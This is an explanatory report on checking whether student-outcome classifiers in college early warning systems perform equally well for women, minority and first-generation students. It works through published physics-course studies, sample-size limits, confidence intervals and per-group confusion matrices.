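# Testing whether a student-outcome classifier trained mostly on majority students is fair to women, minority and first-generation students

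## How student-outcome classifiers work and whom they learn from

A student-outcome classifier is a model that predicts which current students are likely to pass a course or finish a degree and which are likely to fail, withdraw or drop out. Colleges and schools build these models from the records of past students, whose results they know. The model is usually part of an "early warning system", which sends the names of at-risk students to an adviser or teacher.

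The practice is common in US higher education. Education Next's *Big Data on Campus*, an older source, estimated that 1,400 institutions had invested in predictive analytics and linked the trend to pressure to raise completion rates. In the *2026 Survey of Campus Chief Technology/Information Officers* (Flaherty and Custer, 2026), 54% of respondents said their college uses predictive analytics to identify at-risk students early, and 17% said their college does not use it for student success at all. These figures are rough because only 130 of the 2,379 officers invited took part.

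A model of this kind depends on which students' records it learns from. In a physics course for engineers, most past students are men, and at many US universities most are White and have a parent with a degree. Women, minority students and first-generation students (those whose parents did not complete a four-year degree) make up a small share of the examples. A college that acts on the predictions needs to know whether they are as good for these students as for everyone else.

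### What goes in and what comes out

The inputs are mostly data a registrar already has. In *Using Machine Learning to Identify the Most At-Risk Students in Physics Classes*, Yang, DeVore and colleagues (2020) used college grade point average (GPA) at the start of the course, high school GPA, percentile scores on the ACT or SAT admissions tests, the share of attempted credit hours completed, credit from Advanced Placement and transfer courses, and whether the student arrived ready for calculus. They also used gender, minority status and first-generation status. For some students they added data from the class: homework averages, exam scores, a physics pretest, and points for answering questions in lectures. Other systems use a wider range of data. According to Insight Into Academia's *The Power of Prediction*, the warning signs at Georgia State University include fewer logins to the course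 website, a missed quiz and a late tuition payment.

The model turns these inputs into a risk score for each student, a number between 0 and 1. Students whose scores exceed a chosen cut-off, called the decision threshold, are flagged. At Georgia State, a flag prompts an adviser to call, email or text the student. The physics department that Yang and colleagues worked with was considering less direct uses, such as assigning its more experienced teaching assistants to the laboratory sections with the lowest average chance of success.

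Many colleges buy their model from a vendor and never see how it works. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes contracts that generally bar the college from inspecting or changing anything except the data it supplies and the scores it gets back. The physics studies are useful partly because the researchers built the models themselves and published their methods.

### A small example: one tree, then a forest

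To build a classifier, researchers split their past students into two groups. The model learns from the training data, which contain both the records and the results of the first group. The second group is held back to provide the test data. The researchers run the finished model on this group's records alone and compare its predictions with the actual results. Without the second group, they could only measure how well the model fits students whose results were used to build it.

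A decision tree is the simplest model to follow by hand. Yang and colleagues drew one for 1,683 students who took introductory mechanics between fall 2016 and spring 2019, using what the instructor could know by the end of week 2. Half of these students were training data, and about 10% of them got a D or an F or withdrew. The algorithm tries each variable at each possible cut-off and keeps the split that leaves the two resulting groups as uniform as possible in outcome, one mostly passing and the other with as many failures as it can manage. Here the best first split was a homework average of 62%. Among the students below that line, the best next split was a college GPA of 2.5. The published percentages, scaled to 1,000 training students and rounded, come out like this:

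| Group of students | Number | Failed or withdrew | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Homework below 62% | 80 | 42 | 53% |
| Homework below 62% and GPA below 2.5 | 30 | 25 | 83% |
| Homework 62% or above | 920 | 58 | 6% |

Two questions are enough to find a small group at high risk of failing. But more than half of the failures are in the bottom row, among students whose homework looked fine, and a flag based on homework alone would miss all of them. So the algorithm keeps splitting, unless something stops it, until all the students in each final group have the same outcome. By then, many of the splits reflect chance patterns among these students and will not hold for the next class.

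A random forest deals with that problem by growing many trees and combining their predictions. Each tree is trained on its own random sample of the training students, drawn with replacement, so some students appear more than once and others not at all. The trees also use random subsets of the k variables, √k at a time, which means three or four when there are fourteen. This restriction keeps a strong predictor such as college GPA from dominating every tree and makes the trees' mistakes less alike. To score a new student, the program runs the student's record through all the trees and calculates the share that predict "fail".

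The decision threshold sets how large that share must be for the model to flag a student. If 35 trees in 100 vote "fail" for a student, the model does not flag her under the software's default threshold of 50%, but it does under a threshold of 32%. The choice matters a great deal when few students fail. On a larger sample of 7,184 students, Yang and colleagues found that the default model flagged only 16% of the students who went on to fail, a share known as recall. Lowering the threshold to 32% raised recall to 43% but reduced precision, the share of flagged students who do fail, from 57% to 44%.

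Pace, Hansen and Stewart (2024), in *Exploring techniques to improve machine learning's identification of at-risk students*, tried other algorithms on 2,061 mechanics students and chose a threshold that gave equal weight to classifying failing and passing students correctly. Their best model correctly identified 83% of the failing students and 81% of the passing ones. This was a large improvement in recall, but only about one student in ten failed the course. In a class of 1,000, those rates mean roughly 83 correct flags and 171 false alarms, so about two in three flagged students would have passed.

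### What each error costs a student

A classifier can err by missing a student who will fail or by raising a false alarm about one who will pass.

McConvey and colleagues illustrate both with invented students, drawn from fieldwork and records at an Ontario college. An international student in his first semester is struggling with coursework in his third language. Past international students at the college mostly finished, so the model scores him as safe, and no adviser hears of him until he fails to register for the winter term. A nineteen-year-old who is the first in her family to attend college gets a flag largely because of her postal code, her funding source and her first-generation status. She is managing well. The flag uses up one of the adviser's few appointments, and to her it reads as a judgment that she does not belong. (McConvey and colleagues treat success as the "positive" prediction,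 so what they call a false positive is the missed student.)

When a flag leads to an offer of help, a student the classifier misses usually loses more than one it flags by mistake. How much more depends on the risk and expense of the help, and on whether it works. DeVore, Yang and Stewart (2020), in *Extending Machine Learning to Predict Unbalanced Physics Course Outcomes*, suggest favouring recall where an intervention is inexpensive and carries no risk, and precision where it is expensive or could do harm. A college cannot assume that the help works. Education Week (2024) reported on a Harvard study of one large school district, where a warning system improved attendance but not for low-income students.

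When a college uses the same prediction to decide who gets into a programme or course, a false alarm becomes the more harmful error for the student. A student who would have passed is denied a place, and because she never takes the course, nobody finds out that the prediction was wrong. A student whose risk the model misses gets in and may fail the course, but he has had his chance. Some colleges already use predictions this way. Georgetown University describes colleges that use predictive systems to identify and support students at risk of failing in their intended major, and "sometimes redirect" them.

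Whether a gap between groups hurts the smaller group depends on how the college uses the flag. Yang and colleagues' model flagged minority students more readily than others. Such a model directs more help to them in a tutoring programme, but shuts more of them out if the college uses it for admission. Yang and colleagues argue that the predictions are too often wrong to restrict who gets tutoring, so it should stay open to everybody, and instructors should use the model only to choose whom they make a special effort to encourage.

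### One model for everyone

A college fits one model to all its past students, most of whom are majority students. It then applies that model, with the same threshold, to women, minority students and first-generation students in the test data. The fairness question is whether the predictions are about as good for each of these groups as for the students who make up most of the training data.

The training data includes some students from the smaller groups, but not many. The women in it, for example, took the same course at the same university as the women in the test data. Moving a model to another university adds further difficulties, because the grading and teaching change along with the students.

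A classifier can have high overall accuracy and still do poorly for a small group, because overall accuracy is an average weighted by group size. If a group makes up 5% of students and the model is 10 percentage points less accurate for that group than for the rest, overall accuracy is only half a point lower than it would be without the gap. A difference that small is easy to miss, so evaluators need to measure the group's accuracy separately.

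### The physics studies

In *Using machine learning to predict physics course outcomes*, Zabriskie, Yang and colleagues (2019) at West Virginia University predicted which students would get less than a B in two introductory physics courses, mechanics and electromagnetism. With data from the first week of class, their predictions were right 73% of the time in mechanics and 81% in electromagnetism. Among the university's own records, college GPA was consistently the most important predictor, but homework grades became more important than GPA after the first exam. Gender, race or ethnicity, and first-generation status were not important predictors.

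Gender's low importance has at least two possible explanations. Researchers measure a variable's importance by removing it from the model and seeing how far performance drops. Gender might score low because it adds nothing once the model has a student's GPA, or because there were so few women that even useful information about them could hardly change overall performance. Zabriskie and colleagues could not tell which. Their finding also doesn't show that the model is fair, because its predictions could be worse for women than for men even if leaving gender out doesn't lower overall performance.

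Members of the same team took up the problem in two papers in 2020, DeVore and colleagues in February and Yang and colleagues in July. Both drew on the records of 7,184 students who took introductory calculus-based mechanics at one large eastern university between 2000 and 2018. The university's undergraduates were 80% White. Both papers count as an underrepresented minority (URM) student anyone who is Hispanic or reports a race other than White or Asian. A student can belong to more than one of these groups:

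| Group | Students | Share of sample | Students with the bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7,184 | 100% | 847 |
| Women | 1,270 | 18% | 120 |
| URM students | 388 | 5% | 62 |
| First-generation students | 815 | 11% | 90 |

The two papers define the bad outcome differently. DeVore and colleagues label the 847 students "D or F", and Yang and colleagues label them "D, F or withdrew", yet both report identical average grades and test scores for these students. The count probably includes withdrawals. Both papers report a mean physics grade of 0.05 for the group, with a standard deviation of 0.9. Grades of 0 for an F and 1 for a D cannot produce so wide a spread around so low a mean, so some students must have had a value below zero, which would make sense if the university's data coded a withdrawal that way. The comparison between groups holds under either definition, but "failing" in these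 studies probably includes students who withdrew.

DeVore and colleagues used fourteen variables, all from university records, and no homework or exam scores. They built one model to predict a D or F and another to predict a C, D or F, which 37% of the students received. They chose thresholds that made recall and precision about equal, 0.30 for the first model and 0.45 for the second. Yang and colleagues used nearly the same variables on this sample, with a threshold of 0.32. Both teams trained their models on half of the students and tested them on the other half. Researchers who want the strongest model normally use more than half of the students for training, but these teams needed enough students from the small groups in each half.

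Changes in teaching over those eighteen years also weaken the sample. The department moved from traditional lectures to small-group tutorials with student assistants, then kept the assistants in only some sections, so records from 2003 and 2017 come from rather different courses. Yang and colleagues got better predictions from the 1,683 recent students than from all 7,184, and they suspect this was because teaching was more consistent in those years.

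The study also included a second university, a Hispanic-serving institution in the western US, with 926 students from 2017. Of these students, 43% were URM, 48% were first-generation and 28% were women. If the gaps at the first university came from small numbers of these students, they should shrink in a class like this one. The comparison is imperfect because fewer variables were available and more students failed (about 20%).

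### Two kinds of imbalance

The table for the 7,184 students shows two kinds of imbalance. Only 12% of the students failed (outcome imbalance), and few were women, URM or first-generation (group imbalance). Outcome imbalance makes a model poor at spotting failure in any group, including men, and is why the default threshold caught so few failing students. Group imbalance may also cause the model to fit the majority's patterns and work less well for other students.

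Correcting one imbalance does little to correct the other. Undersampling, for example, randomly drops members of the larger group from the training data until the two groups are the same size. If a researcher drops passing students until there are as many passing as failing students, women still make up only about 16% of the training data, slightly less than before. If she instead drops men until there are as many men as women, the share of students who failed is still only about 11%. Lowering the threshold for everybody likewise flags more students but adds no women to the training data.

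The two shortages also compound each other. The most important examples for teaching a model to recognise a URM student at risk are URM students who failed, and the university had 62 of them in eighteen years. The even split leaves about 31 for training and 31 for testing.

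## Setting up a test that can detect gaps for small groups

A fairness test compares a score such as recall between one group of students and the rest. To set one up, an evaluator defines the groups, counts the students in each by outcome, divides them between training and test data, and chooses how to calculate a margin of error for every score. The evaluator counts students before training a model because the counts often show that a group is too small for the test to detect a gap.

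### Counting students by group and outcome

Recall is the share of failing students that the classifier flags, so students who pass add no evidence about it. The physics dataset is large for education research, but its test half has only about 31 URM students with a D or an F. Flagging one more of them raises the group's recall by about three percentage points.

The table below gives the counts that DeVore and colleagues published. The margins of error were calculated for this report with the usual formula for a proportion, 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is recall and n is the number of students in the test half with the bad outcome. Recall is set at 45% for a D or F and 70% for a C, D or F, about what the models achieved.

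| Group | D/F, all years | D/F, test half | Margin on recall (points) | C/D/F, all years | C/D/F, test half | Margin on recall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 727 | 364 | ±5 | 2,264 | 1,132 | ±3 |
| Women | 120 | 60 | ±13 | 414 | 207 | ±6 |
| First-generation | 90 | 45 | ±15 | 321 | 160 | ±7 |
| URM | 62 | 31 | ±18 | 181 | 90 | ±9 |

Counting a C as a bad outcome triples the number of URM cases. This is an easy way to make the test better at detecting gaps, but it changes what the test measures, since students with a C have passed.

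The false-alarm rate is the share of passing students whom the model wrongly flags. The test half has about 163 URM students who passed, so this rate is much easier to measure for them than recall. The same test data can include enough students to compare false alarms but too few to compare missed students. Precision depends on how many students the model flags.

### Choosing the split

*Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers, 2025) reports that education researchers typically hold back 20% of their students for testing. In the physics data, that would leave 12 URM students with a D or F in the test set. DeVore and colleagues chose an even split because they wanted at least 100 students from every group in each half. Of the three smaller groups, only women and first-generation students reach 100 in the test half, and only for the C/D/F outcome.

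With an ordinary random split, the number of students from small groups in the test half also varies by chance. About 23 to 39 of the 62 URM students could land there. A stratified split avoids this by dividing each combination of group and outcome separately. In *Inside the Black Box*, Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024) split their data this way by race and outcome to predict which students in a national US study would earn a bachelor's degree. They repeated this with 30 different splits. Their fairness measures hardly changed for White students but varied much more for Black and Hispanic students, depending on which students were in the test data, so a single split could easily give an unusual result.

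Cross-validation makes better use of a small group. The researcher divides the data into, say, five parts and trains five models, each on four of the parts, then tests each model on the remaining part. Every student is tested once, so all 62 count towards recall, but recall is then measured across five slightly different models.

### How many cases are enough

DeVore and colleagues measured how sample size affects the scores. They held the test data fixed, randomly cut the training data to various sizes, and trained 1,000 forests at each size. Performance rose slightly until the training data held about 100 students with the bad outcome, then levelled off. Most of those 100 were majority students. The researchers thought each smaller group probably also needs about 100 students with the bad outcome, but this experiment did not test that.

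Shrinking the test data did not change the average scores but made individual scores vary more. The researchers measured this variation by the standard deviation, the typical distance of a score from its average over repeated draws. To bring the standard deviation for recall down to 0.025, which gives a margin of about five points either way, they needed 260 test students with a C, D or F. For students with a D or F, they give two figures, 160 and 175. For precision, they needed 300.

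The D/F figures are probably too low for a model in actual use. The researchers obtained them at the default threshold, where recall was about 20%, and measuring recall takes more students the closer it is to 50%. The formula above requires 256 failing students at a recall of 20% and about 400 at 45%. The published figures may be lower because subsets of one dataset share many students and so differ less from each other than new classes would. At its past rate, the university would need more than a century to collect 400 failing URM students.

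### Putting an interval on a score

The simple formula works for recall and other plain shares. For more complicated scores, researchers usually use the bootstrap, which imitates the drawing of new classes by resampling the students they already have:

1. From the test data, draw as many students as there are, at random and with replacement.
2. Recompute each group's score, and the gap between groups, on this new set.
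3. Repeat a few thousand times.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results. The range that remains is a 95% interval.

McConvey and colleagues did this with 5,000 draws in their audit of an early warning system. Their smallest gender category was 42 students whose gender was unknown. After one of the fairness corrections, the model caught 71% of the at-risk students in this category, which is consistent with 17 out of 24. The interval ran from 52% to 88%.

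They kept the trained model fixed, so their intervals account for chance variation in which students were in the test data, but not in the training data. That is the right choice for a college that has bought a finished model and wants to know how it treats students. A researcher who claims that a *method* produces fair models also has to retrain on every draw, and will get wider intervals. *Inference for the Generalization Error*, an older paper on evaluating learning algorithms, proposes variance estimates for this broader question.

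### Two papers, two rules

DeVore et al. and Yang et al. both repeated their analysis on 200 random resamples and published the average and standard deviation of every score. Their results for women are almost the same. Recall for a D or F was 0.39 in the February paper and 0.38 in the July paper, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both. But they used different rules to decide whether such a score differs from the overall score, and reached different conclusions.

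DeVore and colleagues divided the standard deviation by 14.1, the square root of 200, to get a standard error, and called a difference significant if the standard errors did not overlap. For women's recall, this gives a standard error of 0.0035, which makes the difference from the overall figure of 0.46 look very large compared with the standard error. Dividing by 14.1 would be correct if the 200 resamples were separate groups of students, but they all come from the same 7,184 people, so the result shows only how precisely the average over resamples was estimated. Using 20,000 resamples would make the standard error ten times smaller, even though the data would still include only 120 women with a D or F.

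By this rule, almost any difference is significant. First-generation students had a recall of 0.45 against 0.46 overall, and the standard errors (0.004 and 0.001) do not overlap. Among the 45 first-generation students in the test half who got a D or F, that gap is less than half a student. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* examines a closely related procedure, a t test over several random splits. In some situations, this t test gives false positives so often that the article concludes it "should never be used".

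Yang and colleagues did not divide the standard deviation, which is much closer to the real uncertainty. They found that the groups' scores were within one standard deviation of the overall model's and concluded that it predicted their outcomes with "approximately equal accuracy". But a small difference relative to the noise doesn't show that the groups are equal. Smaller groups have larger standard deviations, which make this test easier to pass. Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026) warn against the same mistake with p-values in *Beyond "Biased or Not"*, because a non-significant result for a small group often means only that there were too few students to find a gap.

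Some of Yang and colleagues' own scores also do not fit the description. Overall accuracy was 87% for all students (with a standard deviation of one point), 80% for URM students (two points) and 90% for women (one point). The scores for URM students and women each differ from the score for all students by about three standard deviations or more.

### Working out the gap between women and men

Neither paper gives an interval for the gap between women and men, but their published figures are enough to calculate one. Yang and colleagues' model caught 43% of about 424 failing students in the test half, or 182. It caught 38% of the 60 women, or 23. That leaves 159 of 364 men, a recall of 0.44. The gap is 6 points, and its 95% interval is

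gap ± 1.96 × √( r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂)/n₂ ),

where r₁ and n₁ are recall and the number of failing students among women, and r₂ and n₂ are the same for men. The result runs from −8 to +19 points.

The next table repeats the calculation for the other groups, and for the C/D/F outcome with DeVore and colleagues' model. A positive gap means that the model misses more of the group than of other students. (DeVore and colleagues' abstract swaps the C/D/F figures for URM and first-generation students; these follow the body of the paper.)

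| Outcome | Group | Recall in the group (cases) | Recall among all others (cases) | Gap (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D/F | Women | 0.38 (60) | 0.44 (364) | +6 | −8 to +19 |
| D/F | First-generation | 0.44 (45) | 0.43 (379) | −1 | −16 to +14 |
| D/F | URM | 0.48 (31) | 0.43 (393) | −5 | −24 to +13 |
| C/D/F | Women | 0.61 (207) | 0.70 (1,132) | +9 | +2 to +17 |
| C/D/F | First-generation | 0.67 (160) | 0.69 (1,179) | +2 | −5 to +10 |
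| C/D/F | URM | 0.78 (90) | 0.68 (1,249) | −10 | −19 to −1 |

The D/F result for women is inconclusive because it is compatible both with no gap and with a model that misses far more failing women than failing men. The C/D/F gap is detectable, and the model catches a smaller share of women than of men who get a C, D or F. A difference in failure rates may explain part of this gap. For URM students, the model catches a larger share of those who get a C, D or F than it does for other students, but the interval for that gap only just excludes zero.

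These intervals don't include variation from retraining, which would widen them. But DeVore and colleagues describe their resamples as random subsets of the full sample, so over 200 repetitions the averages may draw on all 120 failing women, not just 60. Using the full sample's counts narrows the women's intervals to −4 to +15 for a D or F and +4 to +15 for a C, D or F. The conclusions for women are the same either way. They also hold with DeVore and colleagues' own D/F model, where the gap is 8 points, with an interval of −5 to +22.

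An evaluator can do a similar calculation before training anything, to find how large a gap must be for the test to detect it four times out of five. With 60 failing women and 364 failing men, the gap must be about 19 points. Detecting a 6-point gap that often would take about 640 failing women in the test data, with men in proportion, and detecting the C/D/F gap would take about 240 women. Both sample sizes are uncertain because they are calculated from uncertain estimates of the gaps. *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the required sample size as the measure of bias, so that a classifier counts as less biased if it takes more students to establish a difference in error rates.

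Even a few hundred cases may be too few to show whether a gap of this size is real. Choi and colleagues trained a model on public data from 3,630 college students who had either graduated or dropped out. It missed 68% of the women who dropped out and 62% of the men who did. The test data held roughly 210 dropouts of each sex, and the interval for this 6-point gap ran from −3 to +15. They used Newcombe's hybrid score method, which is more dependable than the simple formula when counts are low. On the physics figures it gives almost the same intervals, −8 to +18 for a D or F and +3 to +17 for a C, D or F.

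### Gaps that appear by chance

Many education studies compare groups across all thresholds. For each group, they plot recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient, which gives a ROC curve. They then measure the area between the two groups' curves, called ABROCA (absolute between-ROC area). ABROCA is zero if the curves are identical and can never be negative, so when there is no true gap, random variation can only raise it.

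Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, measured how far chance alone can raise ABROCA above zero. They simulated two equally large groups for whom a model worked equally well, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 test students, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. With 100 students, the middle 95% of values began at 0.03, so a researcher could easily have reported a bias that did not exist. Chance values were highest when one group and one outcome each made up 90% of the data, which is close to the usual situation in at-risk prediction.

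Borchers later proposed a randomization test. The researcher shuffles the group labels among the test students many times, recomputes ABROCA after each shuffle, and counts how often the shuffled value exceeds the value for the real labels. If it rarely does, chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

This guards against false findings but cannot make up for a shortage of students. Borchers measured the true gap as a difference in AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing student gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen passing one. With 500 test students in each group, the test had an 80% chance of finding a gap only if the AUCs differed by at least 0.1. Detecting a difference of 0.05 often took well over 2,000 test students. When 90% of students belonged to one group, or 90% had the same outcome, the test usually missed even a difference of 0.1 among 2,000 students. The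 physics test half has 3,592 students, but 95% are not URM and 88% passed.

For very small groups, chance can also skew the measured gap in one direction. Some studies accept groups of only ten students. Choi and colleagues simulated a group of that size alongside 990 other students, with a failure rate of 10% and an AUC of 0.9 in both groups. The middle 90% of the AUC differences ran from −0.34 to +0.12, so a model that works equally well for both groups would often look much worse for the small one.

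### Whom to compare with whom

Both physics papers compare each group's score with the overall score, which understates the gap because the overall score includes the group itself. For women the effect is small, 5 points instead of 6, because they are only 14% of the failing students. It is much larger for a big group. At the second university in Yang and colleagues' study, recall was 0.45 for first-generation students and 0.37 overall. If half of the failing students there were first-generation, which is a guess based on their 48% share of the class, recall for the others was about 0.29 and the real gap was 16 points, not 8. Comparing a group with everyone outside it avoids this problem and gives two groups with no students in common, as the interval formula requires.

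Gándara and colleagues compared each racial group with all the others, then compared Black, Hispanic and multiracial students as one group with White and Asian students as another. Pooling put more students in each group and narrowed the intervals, but it obscured that the models were more unfair to Black students than to Hispanic students. The "URM" category in the physics papers also pools several groups, and with 62 failing students the researchers could hardly have divided it further.

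Groups also overlap. A first-generation minority woman counts in three rows of the table above, so the rows are not independent evidence. A model may do badly for minority women even if its averages for women and for minority students look acceptable. Checking this requires a separate count for minority women. If gender and minority status are unrelated among students with a D or F, about 9 of the 62 URM students with those grades were women, which leaves four or five for the test half. Adding first-generation status reduces the expected number to about one student in eighteen years.

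At that size the bootstrap fails too. If the test data contain four failing minority women and the model flags none of them, every resample of those four gives a recall of zero, so the interval runs from zero to zero and wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) describes this problem in small intersectional groups, where resampling tends to produce intervals that are off-centre and too narrow. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) recommends a Bayesian interval whenever any count is in single digits. In the simplest version, the evaluator starts by treating every possible recall as equally likely and then updates on the data. For none out of four, the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 52%, a width that reflects how little evidence four students provide.

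Small counts also make the scores coarse. With four students, recall can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, while among 364 men it can take 365 values. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues, 2025) shows that this kind of arithmetic alone can distort a comparison between groups of very different sizes.

### Students with no group label

Colleges often lack a group label for some students. In the physics data, students reported their own first-generation status, and the university recorded gender only as man or woman. The evaluator has to decide how to treat students who did not answer. Putting them in the majority group by default makes the two groups more alike in the data and may make a real gap look smaller. Leaving them out is safe only if they resemble the other students, and those who skip a form may well be the ones having trouble. Gándara and colleagues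 dropped students with missing data from their main results but also ran the analysis with imputed values for comparison. McConvey and colleagues kept "unknown" as a separate gender category, which keeps those students in the evaluation, although the category's intervals are very wide.

### Testing many groups at once

Each extra comparison raises the chance of finding a gap by luck. Of the 216 intervals that McConvey and colleagues computed, about 11 would miss the true value even if the method worked perfectly. If there were no true gaps and the six intervals in the table of physics gaps were independent, there would still be a 26% chance that at least one excluded zero.

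A simple correction divides the usual 5% cut-off by the number of comparisons. The C/D/F gap for women has a p-value of about 0.01, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear in about one test in a hundred if there were no real gap. It passes if the evaluator planned three comparisons, one for each group (a cut-off of 0.017), and is borderline with six (0.008). The URM gap, at about 0.03, fails both. The correction also makes real gaps harder to find, a particular problem for small groups, so it helps to choose one or two main comparisons before looking at any results. An evaluator can still publish the intervals for all the other groups as leads to check on next year's students.

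## Computing accuracy, precision and kappa for each group

Once a trained model has made a prediction for every student in the test data, the evaluator counts four outcomes separately for each group. A true positive (TP) is a student who failed and was predicted to fail, while a false negative (FN) is a student who failed but was predicted to pass. A false positive (FP) is a student who passed but was predicted to fail, and a true negative (TN) is a student who passed and was predicted to pass. The two-by-two table of these counts is the group's confusion matrix.

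### The scores and what an adviser learns from them

All the scores below except AUC come straight from the four counts. N is the number of students in the group.

| Score | Formula | What it tells an adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / N | How often the model is right about a student |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | The share of failing students whose names reach the adviser |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | The share of passing students whom the model leaves alone |
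| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | The share of students on the list who will really fail |
| Negative predictive value | TN / (TN + FN) | The share of students not on the list who will pass |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | Recall and precision combined |
| Cohen's kappa | (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) | How far the list beats a random list of the same length |
| AUC | Share of pairs, one failing and one passing student, in which the failing student has the higher risk score | How well the model ranks students, wherever the threshold is |

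In the formula for kappa, p₀ is the accuracy and pₑ is the accuracy that chance would give.

A useless model can get a perfect score on some of these measures. If it flags every student, its recall is 1, but its precision in the physics data is only 0.12, the failure rate. F1 is low for such a model because it is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which stays close to the lower of the two. F1 does not count students whom the model correctly leaves unflagged, so adding more of them to the class does not change it.

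### The published scores

In July 2020, Yang and colleagues published these scores for each group in the test half of their 7,184 students, with standard deviations over the resamples:

| Group | Accuracy | Recall | Specificity | Precision | Kappa | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 0.87 ± 0.01 | 0.43 ± 0.02 | 0.93 ± 0.01 | 0.44 ± 0.02 | 0.36 ± 0.02 | 0.68 ± 0.01 |
| Women | 0.90 ± 0.01 | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 0.49 ± 0.06 | 0.37 ± 0.05 | 0.67 ± 0.03 |
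| URM students | 0.80 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.07 | 0.86 ± 0.02 | 0.40 ± 0.06 | 0.32 ± 0.06 | 0.67 ± 0.04 |
| First-generation students | 0.87 ± 0.01 | 0.44 ± 0.06 | 0.92 ± 0.01 | 0.42 ± 0.06 | 0.35 ± 0.05 | 0.68 ± 0.03 |

The classifier performs almost the same for first-generation students as for everyone else. Its accuracy is highest for women and lowest for URM students, while its recall is highest for URM students and lowest for women.

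### Rebuilding the confusion matrices

The paper gives rates but no counts for each group. Anyone can reconstruct the counts approximately, because DeVore and colleagues published the number of passing and failing students in each group. For women, the steps are:

1. Half of the 1,270 women is 635, of whom about 60 failed and 575 passed.
2. Recall is 0.38, so the model caught about 23 of the 60 and missed 37.
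3. Precision is 0.49, so those 23 were about half of the women it flagged. That makes 47 flags, of which 24 were false alarms.
4. The other 551 women passed without a flag. Specificity comes out at 551/575, or 0.96, which matches the published figure.

The same steps work for URM students. The counts for men are what remains after subtracting the women from the whole test half. All the counts in this table are reconstructed, and the scores come from the counts:

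| | Women | URM students | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students tested | 635 | 194 | 2,957 |
| Caught (TP) | 23 | 15 | 159 |
| Missed (FN) | 37 | 16 | 205 |
| False alarms (FP) | 24 | 22 | 208 |
| Correctly passed (TN) | 551 | 141 | 2,385 |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Recall | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Specificity | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Precision | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Negative predictive value | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
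| F1 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

Some scores differ from the published ones by 0.01 (kappa for women is 0.38 here and 0.37 in the paper) because the paper averages over many splits, while these scores are calculated from whole numbers of students in one hypothetical split. URM students are also counted in the columns for women and men.

The model flags 7% of women, 12% of men and 19% of URM students. Among students who go on to pass, it wrongly flags 4% of women and 13% of URM students. An adviser can also be less confident that an unflagged URM student will pass, because about one in ten of them fails, compared with one in sixteen unflagged women. These differences don't appear in F1, which is almost identical for all three groups because the model's higher precision for women offsets its lower recall.

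### How accuracy misleads

Suppose a college replaced the model with a rule that predicts every student will pass. The rule would identify none of the students who fail, but it would be right about 575 of the 635 women, an accuracy of 0.91, and 163 of the 194 URM students, an accuracy of 0.84. Both figures are slightly better than the model's.

The always-pass rule can be more accurate than a model on other datasets, not just the physics data. Compared with the rule, a model gains one correct prediction for each failing student it catches and loses one for each false alarm. Its accuracy therefore differs from the rule's by (TP − FP)/N, which is negative whenever precision is below 50%. Here the model makes one fewer correct prediction than the rule for women (23 − 24) and seven fewer for URM students (15 − 22). Any model that trades some precision for recall, as a tutoring programme would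 want, risks being less accurate than the rule.

Choosing the model with the highest accuracy can therefore be a mistake. At the default threshold, Yang and colleagues' forest has an accuracy of 0.89, better than both the always-pass rule (0.88) and the tuned version (0.87), but it identifies only 16% of failing students. Accuracy also means little without a baseline. Zabriskie and colleagues' 73% for mechanics is lower than 87%, but it is 10 points above their baseline. They were predicting who would get less than a B, and guessing the more common outcome for every student would have been right only 63% of the time.

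Accuracy is even less suitable for comparing groups. It is an average of recall and specificity, weighted by how many students fail and pass:

accuracy = failure rate × recall + (1 − failure rate) × specificity.

Recall has a weight of only 9% in the accuracy for women. If the model had missed all 60 failing women instead of 37, their accuracy would have dropped by less than four points, to 0.87, and would still have been higher than the men's. Accuracy therefore makes the model look best for women, although it misses a larger share of failing women than of failing men.

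*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example with loans. A model approves every man and refuses every woman, although half of each group would have repaid. Its accuracy is 50% for both groups, so it passes a test of equal accuracy.

The always-pass rule can also look perfectly fair. *Evaluation of group fairness measures in student performance prediction problems* (Le Quy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) compared six models on seven fairness measures. When predicting who would pass the bar exam from US law school records, a model designed for fairness scored zero, the best possible score, on five of the seven. Its accuracy was 0.89, but its balanced accuracy (the plain average of recall and specificity) was exactly 0.5, the same as a model that predicts every candidate will pass. Such a model has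 no gap in recall between White and non-White candidates because it identifies no failing candidate in either group. Le Quy and colleagues ranked the model they tested best on fairness, though they noted its low balanced accuracy.

### What kappa corrects

Kappa's main advantage over accuracy is that it is zero for the always-pass rule, because it measures improvement over the accuracy expected from chance. The model flagged 7.4% of women, and 9.4% failed. If it had flagged the same number at random, it would have correctly flagged about 0.074 × 0.094 of the women and correctly predicted a pass for about 0.926 × 0.906, giving an accuracy of 0.85. The model's actual accuracy was 0.90, so it achieved about 0.06 of the possible 0.15 improvement, which is a kappa of 0.38.

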